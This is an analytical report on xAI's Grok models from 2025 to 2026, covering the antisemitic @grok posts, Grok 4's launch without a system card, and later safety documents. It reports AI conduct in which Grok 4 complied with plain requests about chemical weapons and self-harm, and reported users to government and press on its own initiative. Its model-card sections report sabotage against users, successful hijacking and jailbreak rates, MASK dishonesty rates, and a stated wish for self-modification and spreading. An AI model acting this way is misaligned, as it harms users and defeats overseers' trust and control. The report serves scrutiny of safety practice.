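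Musk undermined his company's account by placing part of the problem in the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes him as writing on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The New York Times tested how far prompts alone could move Grok's answers. By 11 July the updates had shifted them to the right on more than half of the questions, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

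xAI's explanation is therefore probably true of the outburst on 8 July and incomplete for the days before it. The old instructions landed on an account that xAI had been steering towards provocation since at least the weekend, and the model underneath did not resist. Whether xAI had also retrained the model that week, as some observers suspected from Musk's posts, remains open.

### Should the promises made in May have prevented it?

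Because xAI had published some of Grok's prompt text, reporters and outside experts were discussing it by the morning of 8 July. Techdirt's otherwise scathing *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* credits xAI with making the sequence of edits visible. But publication lets people object to a change, not stop it, and it does nothing about text that xAI leaves out. xAI describes its GitHub collection as the prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok account, yet on 8 July the account was running on eleven instructions that were not in the collection. xAI was still copying the prompts over by hand, so Willison suggested having the collection update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even that would have missed the eleven instructions if the software had published the template instead of the finished text that the model received.

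The review requirement had the same gap. xAI had promised that employees could not modify the prompt without review, but in July a change to other code altered it. A reviewer who checked only the prompt file would have seen no change. Comparing the complete text sent to the model before and after each update would have immediately exposed eleven extra lines. Review would not have prevented the edits of 6 July, because the company apparently wanted them.

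xAI's failure in monitoring is the hardest to excuse. In May, the company had promised to respond faster. By its own account, staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and started to investigate. They switched the account off at 3:13 in the afternoon, so it kept posting for more than three hours after they knew.

xAI's normal testing should have caught the problem even earlier. If it tests the account against the range of people on X before each change, as it claims, then it either skipped the tests for this update or ran them without any extremist threads. After the incident it simulated the threads that had set Grok off, to confirm the repair. It could have run much the same simulation on 7 July. Along with that extra testing, xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system, and announced additional monitoring and pre-release checks, without describing them.

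### How X, governments and others responded

X could not judge Grok's posts independently, because Musk had merged it with xAI in March. On 8 July the company deleted posts and stopped Grok's text replies, as *Grok halts text posts after going off rails* (2025) reports, and for a while the account could answer only with pictures. A statement on the account said xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that Grok's posts had not been effectively filtered until then. Linda Yaccarino resigned as X's chief executive the next morning without giving a reason, and her departure had reportedly been planned for months.

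Turkey imposed a ban over Grok replies that insulted its president. But the United States Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI the same month.

CivAI, a civil-society group, had warned about the new prompt on the morning of 8 July. Hansen thought it more aggressive than earlier versions and compared the change to Musk's move to the right. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists and owns PolitiFact, emphasized that chatbots are sensitive to their instructions. He warned that a company that makes its chatbot more politically incorrect will get "a flood" of such posts. PolitiFact asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and got no answer.

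### What a system card could have caught

A system card for Grok 3 would not have prevented the February or May incidents, because developers write system cards around the time of release and both incidents began with a later edit to Grok's system prompt. The incidents were failures of change control, the process by which a company decides who may alter a running product, who must approve the change, and how to undo it. A test showing that Grok followed its system prompt would not have alarmed anyone, because chatbots are supposed to do that.

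The stray code in July was another failure of change control, but Grok's tendency to follow it was a separate problem that testers could have measured in February. They could have placed Grok in hostile threads, under several different prompts, and counted how often it adopted the threads' tone. A system card that reported the result, or even just disclosed that no filter checked the account's posts for hate speech, would have given outsiders grounds to object five months earlier.

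xAI probably would not have written such a card. Its draft framework from February covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published that August, lists malicious use and loss of control as its two main categories of risk. Antisemitic replies to ordinary users fit neither category well. Later cards included more relevant tests. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is roughly what Musk meant by "too compliant". The contents page of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* also lists a test of "epistemic bias". But a model can pass these tests in a plain chat window and still fail on X when it has a bad prompt and is replying to trolls, so the tests would have to cover the account as the public uses it.

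Grok 4, which xAI released without a system card on 9 July, had a fault that tests before launch could easily have found. When users asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it searched for Musk's, although its system prompt did not tell it to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model identified itself as xAI's and so looked up what the company or Musk had said, in order to align itself with them. It did not do this when asked about the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, but when asked about immigration policy, the reasoning it showed users included a search for Musk's views.

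## July and August 2025: Grok 4 is released without a system card, and rivals object

xAI launched Grok 4 late on Wednesday 9 July 2025, the day after the Grok account had praised Hitler on X and, as SiliconANGLE (2025) notes, a few hours after Yaccarino resigned. In an hour-long livestream, Musk and several researchers had the model solve an advanced mathematics problem, draw two colliding black holes and estimate the odds for baseball's World Series. Musk's praise grew as he spoke, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*. Grok 4 was first smarter than almost all graduate students, a few minutes later at PhD level in everything, and a minute after that better than PhD level. Nobody on the livestream mentioned the previous day's posts. Musk did talk about danger in general. He said that making an AI smarter than humans was frightening but would probably turn out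 well, and that if it didn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen", as quoted in Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ as the AI Race Heats Up*.

Subscribers could use the model immediately for $30 a month. A $300 plan added Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model on the same problem and has them compare findings. Developers also got access on the first day, unlike with Grok 3. The launch was too broad to be described as a limited trial, and xAI did not describe it that way. Its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), calls the product "the most intelligent model in the world".

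xAI also trained Grok 4 differently from Grok 3. Language models usually do most of their training by predicting text. Developers can then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. xAI says it ran this second stage at the same scale as the first, on its cluster of 200,000 graphics chips, with more than ten times the computing power it had used before. It also trained the model to run code and search the web and X. Because of these changes, test results for Grok 3 would have been a poor guide to Grok 4 even if there had been any.

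The Grok 4 announcement gives benchmark scores, describes a new voice mode and lists data protection certificates for business customers. It does not mention safety testing, though Grok 3 had come with a single sentence on the subject. By then, xAI's promised update to its draft safety framework was about two months late. xAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would be published. It published one on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

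### What Barak and Marks objected to

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that there was no system card and no information about any safety or dangerous-capability evaluation, as Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, so Barak found it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He also thought Grok's new "companion mode" was an attempt to amplify the problem of people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots.

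A system card would have addressed only the complaint about missing information. It would not have made Grok refuse any requests or removed the companions, although a company that has to publish its refusal rates has a reason to improve them first. Barak said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek publish such documents. He added that DeepSeek's R1, which is easy to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards), at least sometimes needs a jailbreak.

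Samuel Marks of Anthropic focused on the missing documentation, calling the launch "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers. He asked which evaluations xAI had run and whether the results would have warranted more safeguards. Nolan writes that Marks also cited Grok 4's tendency to search for Musk's views as a worrying behaviour that nobody had documented before release.

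Both men worked for companies that compete with xAI. Barak acknowledged this, writing that he had not wanted to post about Grok's safety for that reason, but that "it's not about competition". Marks conceded that other companies also "have issues" with safety testing, though he named Google and OpenAI and not his own employer. Anyone could check their central point, that xAI had not published a system card. Their suggestion that xAI might not have tested the model at all was harder to support, because an outsider could not know that.

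### Hendrycks's reply

Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, answered that it was "false" to say the company had done no dangerous-capability evaluations. Marks had written that Google and OpenAI at least do something to assess safety before release and document what they find, and that "xAI does not". If Hendrycks was right, Marks was wrong that xAI had done no assessment, but his criticism about documentation still held. Hendrycks's reply did not address Barak's main complaint, which was about missing information.

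As an adviser to xAI, Hendrycks was in a position to know what the company had tested, but he also had a reason to defend it. He did not name the tests or give any results. Results showing that Grok 4 was of little use to someone building a weapon would have been a strong answer to the critics. If the tests instead showed that it was useful, the safety of the release depended on Grok's refusals and filters.

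xAI later took the second position. According to a comment on a tester's report on LessWrong, *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), the company said that safeguards, and not any lack of ability, kept Grok 4 from helping people misuse biology and chemistry. So even if Hendrycks was entirely correct, the tests could not show that the launch was responsible. That depended on how well the safeguards worked in July.

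### Were Google and OpenAI any better?

xAI was not alone in releasing a model without a safety report. Google had done it in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which the report came late, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card.

Google's case is the closer match to xAI's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was then at the top of LMArena, so Google could hardly have called it too weak to need a report. Google had also made a more specific promise than xAI, which never joined the White House commitments, and in that respect Google's lapse was worse. xAI did eventually publish a card for Grok 4, so the companies' handling of these two models differed only in the length of the delay and what the documents contained.

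In July, however, nobody outside xAI knew that a card was coming. Grok 3 still had none five months after its launch, and xAI would not say whether Grok 4 would ever get one. Nolan writes that Google and OpenAI had been criticized for publishing late, but that most leading developers had provided some public safety information about their most powerful models, while xAI appeared to have skipped the step.

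GPT-4.1 is a weaker comparison. OpenAI did not present it as its most capable model, so the White House pledge did not apply to it. Leaving such models out is reasonable, since a model that can do little that others can't is unlikely to create a new danger. xAI could not use that defence, and it only partly excuses OpenAI. A model can be less capable than its predecessors and also refuse harmful requests less reliably, and customers who build products on it would want to know.

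These cases weaken Marks's claim that xAI had broken with a practice that all the others followed. Companies followed it inconsistently, and the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which Nolan cites, found that no major company was adequately addressing the risks of advanced AI. It credited OpenAI and Anthropic with becoming more transparent.

### What outsiders found when they tested the safeguards

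The anonymous tester whose report appeared on LessWrong tried Grok 4 on 10 and 11 July, just after its launch. The tester asked about chemical weapons, illegal drugs, extremist propaganda and self-harm, among other subjects that any developer would expect a model to refuse. The questions were fairly direct, with at most a thin excuse attached, and involved no role-play or gradual persuasion. Grok 4 answered in detail, often after describing the request as dangerous or illegal in the summary of its reasoning.

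That last observation is the most informative one in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*. Grok 4 apparently recognised the harmful requests and complied, which suggests that xAI had done little to train it to refuse, or that the training had not worked. Every developer struggles with models that don't recognise a harmful request in disguise, but a few plain questions before launch would have revealed this failure.

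Like the early reports on Grok 3, the report gives no refusal rate, no comparison with rival models and no check that the instructions would work. The tester conceded that the answer about nuclear weapons was not very usable. The tests also did not cover malicious code or advanced biological weapons. Barak described Grok's answers similarly, but he may have relied on the same report. Scientific American separately mentions hackers who tricked Grok 4 into giving out dangerous information. Together, these accounts are good evidence that the refusals were weak, but they do not show how much real danger that added.

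By 15 July xAI had added filters that blocked some questions about chemistry, biology and self-harm. The tester called them rudimentary keyword filters and reported that they stopped none of the methods in the original post. On 16 July the tester spoke briefly with a member of xAI's safety staff and saw no further change.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether this mattered. One argued that the chance of an AI system overpowering humanity depends on how capable it is, and that teaching it not to say ugly things has almost no effect on that chance. This reader thought refusals protect a company's brand, and that training models to be harmless may make them slightly worse at supervising other AI systems. A second reader agreed that capability matters more but thought Grok's answers showed negligence at xAI. The first replied that ignoring "safety theater" isn't negligence.

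This defence is reasonable for a company that openly considers refusals pointless, but xAI said it relied on them to prevent misuse. Another commenter argued that if the safeguards did not work, xAI had failed at something basic it had tried to do, and either did not know this or was not telling the truth about it. The tester agreed that Grok 4 posed no threat to humanity's survival, and was more worried about people in a crisis, for whom a refusal is at least an obstacle.

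Microsoft had more evidence than an individual tester because it evaluates many models to sell through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the product page for customers, states that the company found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and scored lower on tests of safety and jailbreak resistance. Microsoft told customers to add safety instructions and its own content filter, warned that the filter might miss some kinds of harm, and advised them to run their own evaluations before deploying the model.

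Microsoft's warning is the strongest outside evidence on the safeguards. Microsoft compared models, which the LessWrong tester had not done, and it had a commercial reason to speak well of a product it was selling. However, it has also invested heavily in OpenAI, so it is not neutral. The page dates from September, so the warning still stood two months after xAI added its filters.

SnitchBench, another informal test, places a model in a simulated workplace with evidence of wrongdoing and counts how often it reports the matter to outsiders on its own initiative. Grok 4 contacted the government in 100% of cases and the press in 80%, while the previous highest rates were 90% and 40%, according to *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review of the model posted on LessWrong. It was also the only model to report its users every time when given email access and only mild instructions. The developer who ran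 the benchmark published all 3,520 test runs so that others could check the count. A business that connects a chatbot to its email would want to know about this behavior beforehand, and a system card is the natural place to disclose it.

### Searching for Musk's opinions

Users saw Grok 4 consult Musk's views on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and abortion as well as immigration. Unlike the July posts, this behavior did not come from the system prompt. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that the model also consistently replied "Hitler" when asked only for its surname. xAI explained that the model had no surname, searched the web for one, and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler", which stemmed from the 8 July scandal.

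xAI corrected both faults in the system prompt. Willison found a new line there telling Grok to answer from its "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later extended that instruction with the words "even when asked", presumably because the first wording had not been enough.

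xAI deserves some credit for fixing the problem quickly and publicly, but it added lines to the system prompt and left the model itself unchanged. Developers who build on Grok 4 write their own system prompts, and the habit might return if those prompts lack the new lines. The episode also supports Marks's point about documentation better than the dispute over weapons does. Asking a new model about a few contested subjects, with its searches visible, takes minutes, and nobody could call the results too dangerous to publish.

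### Where Grok 4 led, and for how long

On several measures, Grok 4 was the best publicly available model in July 2025, when xAI was only two years old. The table shows who ran each test. The first three rows come from Scientific American and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, the fourth from Notebookcheck, the fifth from *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, and the last from *Grok 4 Various Things*.

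| Measure | Who ran the test | Grok 4 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | xAI | 25.4% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | xAI | 38.6% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | xAI, confirmed by the ARC Prize Foundation | 15.9% | Claude Opus 4, 8.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 73 | o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 |
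| METR's 50% time horizon | METR | 1 h 50 min | o3, 1 h 32 min |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 12–14% | o4-mini, 19% |

xAI's most convincing result was on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a rule, which the model must work out and then apply to a new case. xAI brought its score to the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the test, and the foundation ran Grok 4 on puzzles xAI had never had access to. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Scientific American that it had confirmed the results and approved the slide xAI showed at the launch. The foundation considers scores below 10% noisy, and Grok 4 was the first publicly available model to score above that level.

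Because the puzzles were hidden, Grok 4 could not have memorised the answers, but it could have been trained extensively on similar puzzles. *Grok 4 Various Things* suggests that it was, because the score seemed too good for a model that was otherwise less impressive.

Grok 4 kept this lead when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, though it cost $0.73 per puzzle while Grok 4 cost $2 to $4. Grok 4 also led on the older and easier ARC-AGI-1, by about 68% to 65.7%. An early version of o3 that OpenAI never sold had scored nearly 80% on that test the previous December, so Grok 4 ranked first only among models on the market. By the time ARC Prize (2025) reviewed the year's results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, more than double Grok 4's score.

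xAI's claims about Humanity's Last Exam need more care. The exam has 2,500 questions from more than 100 academic fields, written by nearly 1,000 experts. xAI advertised Grok 4 Heavy as the first model to pass 50%, but that score, 50.7%, was for the questions that contain no images. On the full set Heavy reached 44.4%. Both figures come from xAI's own tests, and neither was on the exam's public leaderboard when Scientific American looked that week.

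The size of the lead also depends on the version of Grok 4. The ordinary model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.8 percentage points without tools and by 11.7 with them. Heavy's lead was 17.5 points, at 44.4% to Gemini's 26.9%, but that compares several cooperating copies of one model, which Musk said compare notes instead of voting, with a single copy of another. The Grok 3 charts had a similar problem, because they compared results from 64 attempts with results from one. Artificial Analysis measured 24% for Grok 4, which is close to the proper comparison, the 25.4% xAI reported for the ordinary model without tools. *Grok 4 Various Things* instead compares the 24% with Heavy's 44.4% and presents it as much less dramatic.

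Artificial Analysis ran its full set of benchmarks on Grok 4 independently of xAI, and its index put the model first by three points. Grok 4 led on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and one set of programming problems. It tied with Claude Opus 4 on general knowledge and did not come first on two other programming tests. The overall lead was narrow, and the result is weak evidence of how well the model suits any particular use, but it confirms that Grok 4 belonged in the leading group on these tests.

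METR's time horizon measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs for it, before a model's success rate falls to half. Grok 4's horizon was 18 minutes longer than that of o3, the previous best, according to the figures in tdko's post. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) confirms that the organisation evaluated the model. If the required success rate is 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the lead with about 20 minutes, and Grok 4 was behind them. It could sometimes manage longer tasks than its rivals but was less dependable on short ones. (METR has since enlarged its set of tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so these numbers should not be set beside newer ones.)

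GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 on this measure in August, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. xAI had launched Grok 4 about a month earlier. If it had spent that month on safety tests and better refusals, Grok 4 would have launched behind GPT-5 on this measure but still led on ARC-AGI-2. The dates can show no more than this about any benefit from releasing early, because nobody has established that xAI cut any test short to make the July launch.

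Grok 4's results were weaker on tests that xAI had not advertised. Epoch AI found that it scored below o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. It came fourth on Aider's programming test, behind two versions of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but first on Deep Research Bench, which tests how well a model finds and checks information online. *Grok 4 Various Things* concludes that xAI had not exactly cheated but had trained the model heavily on exam-style problems, and that o3 was better for most practical purposes.

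Users of the model were similarly divided. Alex Olteanu, an editor at the training company DataCamp, praised its mathematics and programming, but told Scientific American that it fell short when he gave it a 170-page document to analyse. Peter Wildeford found it as good on average as Claude 4 or o3, which he considered a big deal because no earlier Grok had been that good. On Yupp, a site where people compare models on their own requests, Grok 4 ranked 66th after some 6,000 uses, below Grok 3. Yupp blamed Grok 4's slowness, although GPT-4.5 was extremely slow and had the site's highest score ever.

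## August 2025 to December 2026: the safety documents that xAI published, and the gaps

On 20 August 2025, six weeks after launching Grok 4, xAI published a system card for the model and the final version of its safety framework. It has since published cards for most of its main models, usually within a week of launch.

| Model | Public release | Date on xAI's card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | none known | – |
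| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4 Fast | by 20 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | none apparent |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | none, after a two-week trial on users |
| Grok 4.20 | by 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | uncertain |
| Grok 4.3 | by 27 May 2026 | uncertain | uncertain |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | none |
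| Grok 4.7 | after Grok 4.6 | uncertain | uncertain |

xAI wrote the dates on the cards itself, and they do not prove that the public could read the documents on those days. The date on xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) is plausible, since Willison was trying out the model a day later. Grok 4.1 launched on the date of its card, but xAI had already tested it on live traffic in a two-week "silent rollout", according to *Musk’s xAI launches Grok 4.1 AI model with sharper emotional intelligence* (2025).

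Two of the gaps are hard to establish. Grok 4.20 was already in xAI's consumer apps when the company wrote its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The model also had a public beta, which the personal blog gu-log reviewed in *Grok 4.20 Beta*, but it is unclear when that beta started. Grok 4.3 reached Google's cloud platform on 27 May 2026. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* links to a "model card" in Google's own catalogue, but that card may be a product page rather than a safety report.

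After Grok 4, Grok 4.5 is the clearest case of a card published late. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch on 8 July, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, complained that the model came with no safety documentation. xAI, which renamed itself SpaceXAI that month, dated the card 14 July, the same day it placed the model on the European market, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). The shared date suggests that xAI prepared the card for the European release and left its other customers without one for six days.

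Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) made the same complaint a month later, calling Grok 4.6 the second release in a row without a model card. This complaint is less convincing, because the Grok 4.5 card was a month old by then and xAI's card for Grok 4.6 is dated the same day as the launch reported in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Either Forkast missed the card or xAI posted it slightly later than its date. Cursor, the coding-software company that helps xAI train its models, says in *Introducing Grok 4.7* that Grok 4.7 also has an "official model card".

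### What the Grok 4 card contains

The Grok 4 card is seven pages long, excluding references. xAI tested both the version it sells to developers and the version in its own apps. It sorted the tests into three groups: how easily people can abuse the model, whether it has worrying tendencies of its own, and how much it knows that could help someone cause serious harm.

To test for abuse, xAI wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent and had another model judge whether Grok refused. Both versions answered 0% of them, after rounding, and no more than 1% when the request came with a jailbreak. Grok did worse when it worked as an agent, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as email. It complied with 14% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious jobs such as fraud. In AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in material the model reads while working, 2% of attempts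 to hijack it succeeded.

The near-perfect refusals differ sharply from the anonymous tester's results in July, when Grok 4 answered plain questions about chemical weapons. xAI gives much of the credit to its system prompt, which now included a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks. It also describes filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. But the card has no figures for the model without these additions, so readers can't tell how much the model had learned to refuse. xAI does admit in the card that earlier Groks had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity".

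The refusal results also contained a mistake. xAI had said its test requests covered six languages, but it disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that the results in the earlier cards came only from the English requests. The 0% for Grok 4 therefore doesn't measure how the model handled requests in Russian or Arabic.

xAI removed the safeguards to measure dangerous knowledge. The developer version beat human experts on both the Virology Capabilities Test (60% to 22.1%) and finding errors in laboratory protocols (47% to 38.4%). It solved 43% of the hacking challenges in Cybench. xAI acknowledged the strong biology results and relied on filters and refusals to keep the risk of misuse low, although outsiders had found the refusals weak at launch.

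xAI did not test knowledge of nuclear or radiological weapons, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information and closely guard the materials. That is a fair argument, though a short test would have been stronger evidence. xAI cites "third-party testing" that put Grok 4 below a human professional at hacking, but it does not name the testers or give their results. To assess the risk of losing control of the model, xAI measured dishonesty, flattery, political bias, and skill at manipulating another AI system. It reported no test of whether Grok would sabotage a task or resist correction. The card also leaves out the two faults that had made the news: the behavior of the @grok account on X and the model's habit of searching for Musk's opinions.

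### Would a card in July have delayed Grok 4?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 29 days after xAI released Grok 4 and 13 days before xAI published the Grok 4 card. If xAI had waited for the card, Grok 4 would have launched after GPT-5 and lost its four weeks as the newest leading model. This is the best example of a possible gain from releasing without a card, because the dates are known and GPT-5 was a strong rival.

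But the example assumes that xAI needed those six weeks to produce the card. Hendrycks had said in July that xAI had already run dangerous-capability evaluations. If so, xAI could have written up the results in a few pages and published them at launch without delaying Grok 4 by even a day. Its later cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.6 are dated the day each model launched.

The card doesn't show whether Hendrycks was right, because xAI gives no dates for the tests. xAI tested the versions "now available to our customers", with safeguards that included filters, and the tester on LessWrong had seen filters appear only after the launch. By contrast, xAI states in the Grok 4 Fast card that it evaluated that model before release.

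An honest card in July would have looked different. xAI would have had to report how often the model answered dangerous requests, or omit those results and invite questions about them. If the results were bad, the company could have published them anyway or spent time on fixes first. Its first filters were working by 15 July, so a launch that day would still have come 23 days before GPT-5. Those filters were crude, though, and nobody outside xAI knows how long better ones took. From the dates, I think omitting the card saved almost no time if the tests had already been done, while launching before the safeguards were ready may have saved between a few days and six weeks.

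### What changed in the later cards

The later cards have enough tests in common for a rough comparison. Where xAI tested more than one version of a model, the figures below are for the reasoning version. The Grok 4.20 figures are for a single copy of the model.

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 0% (English only) | 0% (English only) | 7% | 0% |
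| Malicious tasks accepted (AgentHarm) | 14% | 8% | 14% | 30% |
| Successful hijackings (AgentDojo) | 2% | 0% | 5% | 33% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 10% | 19% | 4% |

Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper and quicker model, did well on refusals but badly on political bias. xAI measures bias by asking paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and having a model judge whether the two answers differ in tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok 4 scored 0.36 and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.79. xAI published the score without commenting on the rise, and the Grok 4.1 card has no such test.

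The Grok 4.1 card is more informative about safeguards, and xAI deserves credit for correcting the language error in it. For the first time, xAI reported how often its filter fails. The filter missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biology and none of those for restricted chemistry. When requests included text designed to fool the filter, it missed 20% of those for biology and 12% of those for chemistry.

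xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allows a system to go into use if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The filter is within that 5% limit for direct requests, but under attack it lets through biology questions at four times the limit. The model may still refuse some of what gets past the filter, so the share of questions that Grok answers could be lower. xAI doesn't give that share, and the framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies under attack. The Grok 4 card has no result for this limit.

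The Grok 4.20 card covers loss of control in the most depth. xAI used an automated auditor, built on a public tool called Petri, to construct scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Grok 4.20 acted against its user in 14% of the sabotage scenarios, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1. In some of these cases, many people might sympathise with the model, such as when an operator was deliberately flooding a village. Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse less often than Grok 4.1 in ordinary chat, but more often (32% against 20%) when a system prompt encouraged the misuse. xAI attributed the increase to the model following system prompts more closely. When asked what it would do without any duties, Grok described modifying itself, spreading and exploring the universe.

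xAI also let outside testers examine an early version of Grok 4.20, both for its refusals and for scheming. It did not name them or publish what they found.

The same card shows a sharp decline in safety that xAI hardly discusses. Successful hijackings rose from 5% to 33%, and accepted malicious tasks from 14% to 30%. xAI wrote that Grok "refuses most requests" on AgentHarm, which is true. It also wrote that training had greatly improved Grok's resistance to attack, which is hard to reconcile with the rise in hijackings. Parts of the text seem to come from the previous card. For example, xAI wrote that the model was worse than humans at a set of genetic cloning problems, but its table shows Grok 4.20 scoring 67% and humans 60%.

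xAI changed the purpose of the document for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) gives its main aim as detailing the model's capabilities, and roughly a third of its 22 pages concern safety. It reports that Grok 4.5 answered 1.1% of harmful requests and 0.73% under jailbreaks, and complied with 7.8% of harmful tasks in an internal hacking test. Although xAI sells the model mainly for agentic work, the card has no results for AgentHarm, AgentDojo or sabotage, so it doesn't show whether xAI had fixed the weaknesses of Grok 4.20.

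xAI revised the card six days later. The first edition gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 0% on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, because the model had refused to take part, and so Grok 4.5 came first with 80.4%. In the revision, SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for the same model, Opus 4.8 has 78.1% and two other rivals are ahead of Grok. xAI also corrected its account of the biology tests: the first edition had described some of them as run with safeguards on, and the revision as run without. The correction matters, because a score of 90.9% on hazardous biology would be alarming with the safeguards on, whereas without them it only measures what the model knows.

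The revision probably introduced a new mistake. Its new scores for a web-search benchmark, 40.7% for Opus 4.8 and 38.4% for Grok 4.5, are identical to those for an unrelated test of database predictions on the previous page. In the first edition, both models scored about 85% on the search benchmark.

SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 also needed corrections within five days, including to its results on hacking, self-harm and honesty. This time, xAI listed the changes at the front. In a separate post on biological safety, xAI reported that Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the tasks that testers had designed to be dangerous and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and that no other model tested passed 50% on both. Measuring both is reasonable, because a model that refuses everything is useless to biologists. Grok still did not refuse about four in ten of the dangerous tasks, though it did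 not necessarily complete them.

### The rule on dishonesty

xAI's framework of August 2025 has one numerical limit for loss of control. The company may deploy a model if its dishonesty rate on MASK is "less than 1 out of 2".

MASK has 1,000 questions. For each one, the tester puts the model in a situation where lying is useful, then asks about the same matter neutrally to find out what the model believes, and compares the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts a belief it holds consistently. A model that lied on 499 questions would meet xAI's limit.

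The true rate of lying can be even higher than the reported one, because a question on which the model has no consistent belief counts as one where it did not lie. If a model has no consistent belief on 200 of 1,000 questions and lies on 430 of the other 800, xAI would report a rate of 43%, but the model would have lied on 54% of the questions where it could lie.

| Model | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
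|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | no |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | no |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | yes |

Grok 4.1 passed by one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a result near 50% by about 1.6 points, so another set of similar questions could easily have put it over the limit. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced how often Grok 4.1 lies, but the model was less honest than Grok 4. Perhaps xAI was comparing it with a version without that training, for which it gives no figure.

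xAI released two models that failed. The first was Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that came out about a week after the framework. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI did not directly acknowledge having broken its rule, and defended the release on the grounds that the model was weaker than Grok 4 at dangerous tasks and unlikely to see wide use as a general assistant.

Grok 4 Fast followed in September. With reasoning off, it still failed after xAI added a line telling it to be truthful, which lowered its dishonesty rate from 63% to 54%. With reasoning on, the same line lowered the rate from 47% to 21%. xAI says in the model card that the deployed system prompt has no explicit instruction against deception, and advises developers to add one. Elsewhere in the same card, it claims to have implemented such an instruction, which it had also promised in the framework a month earlier.

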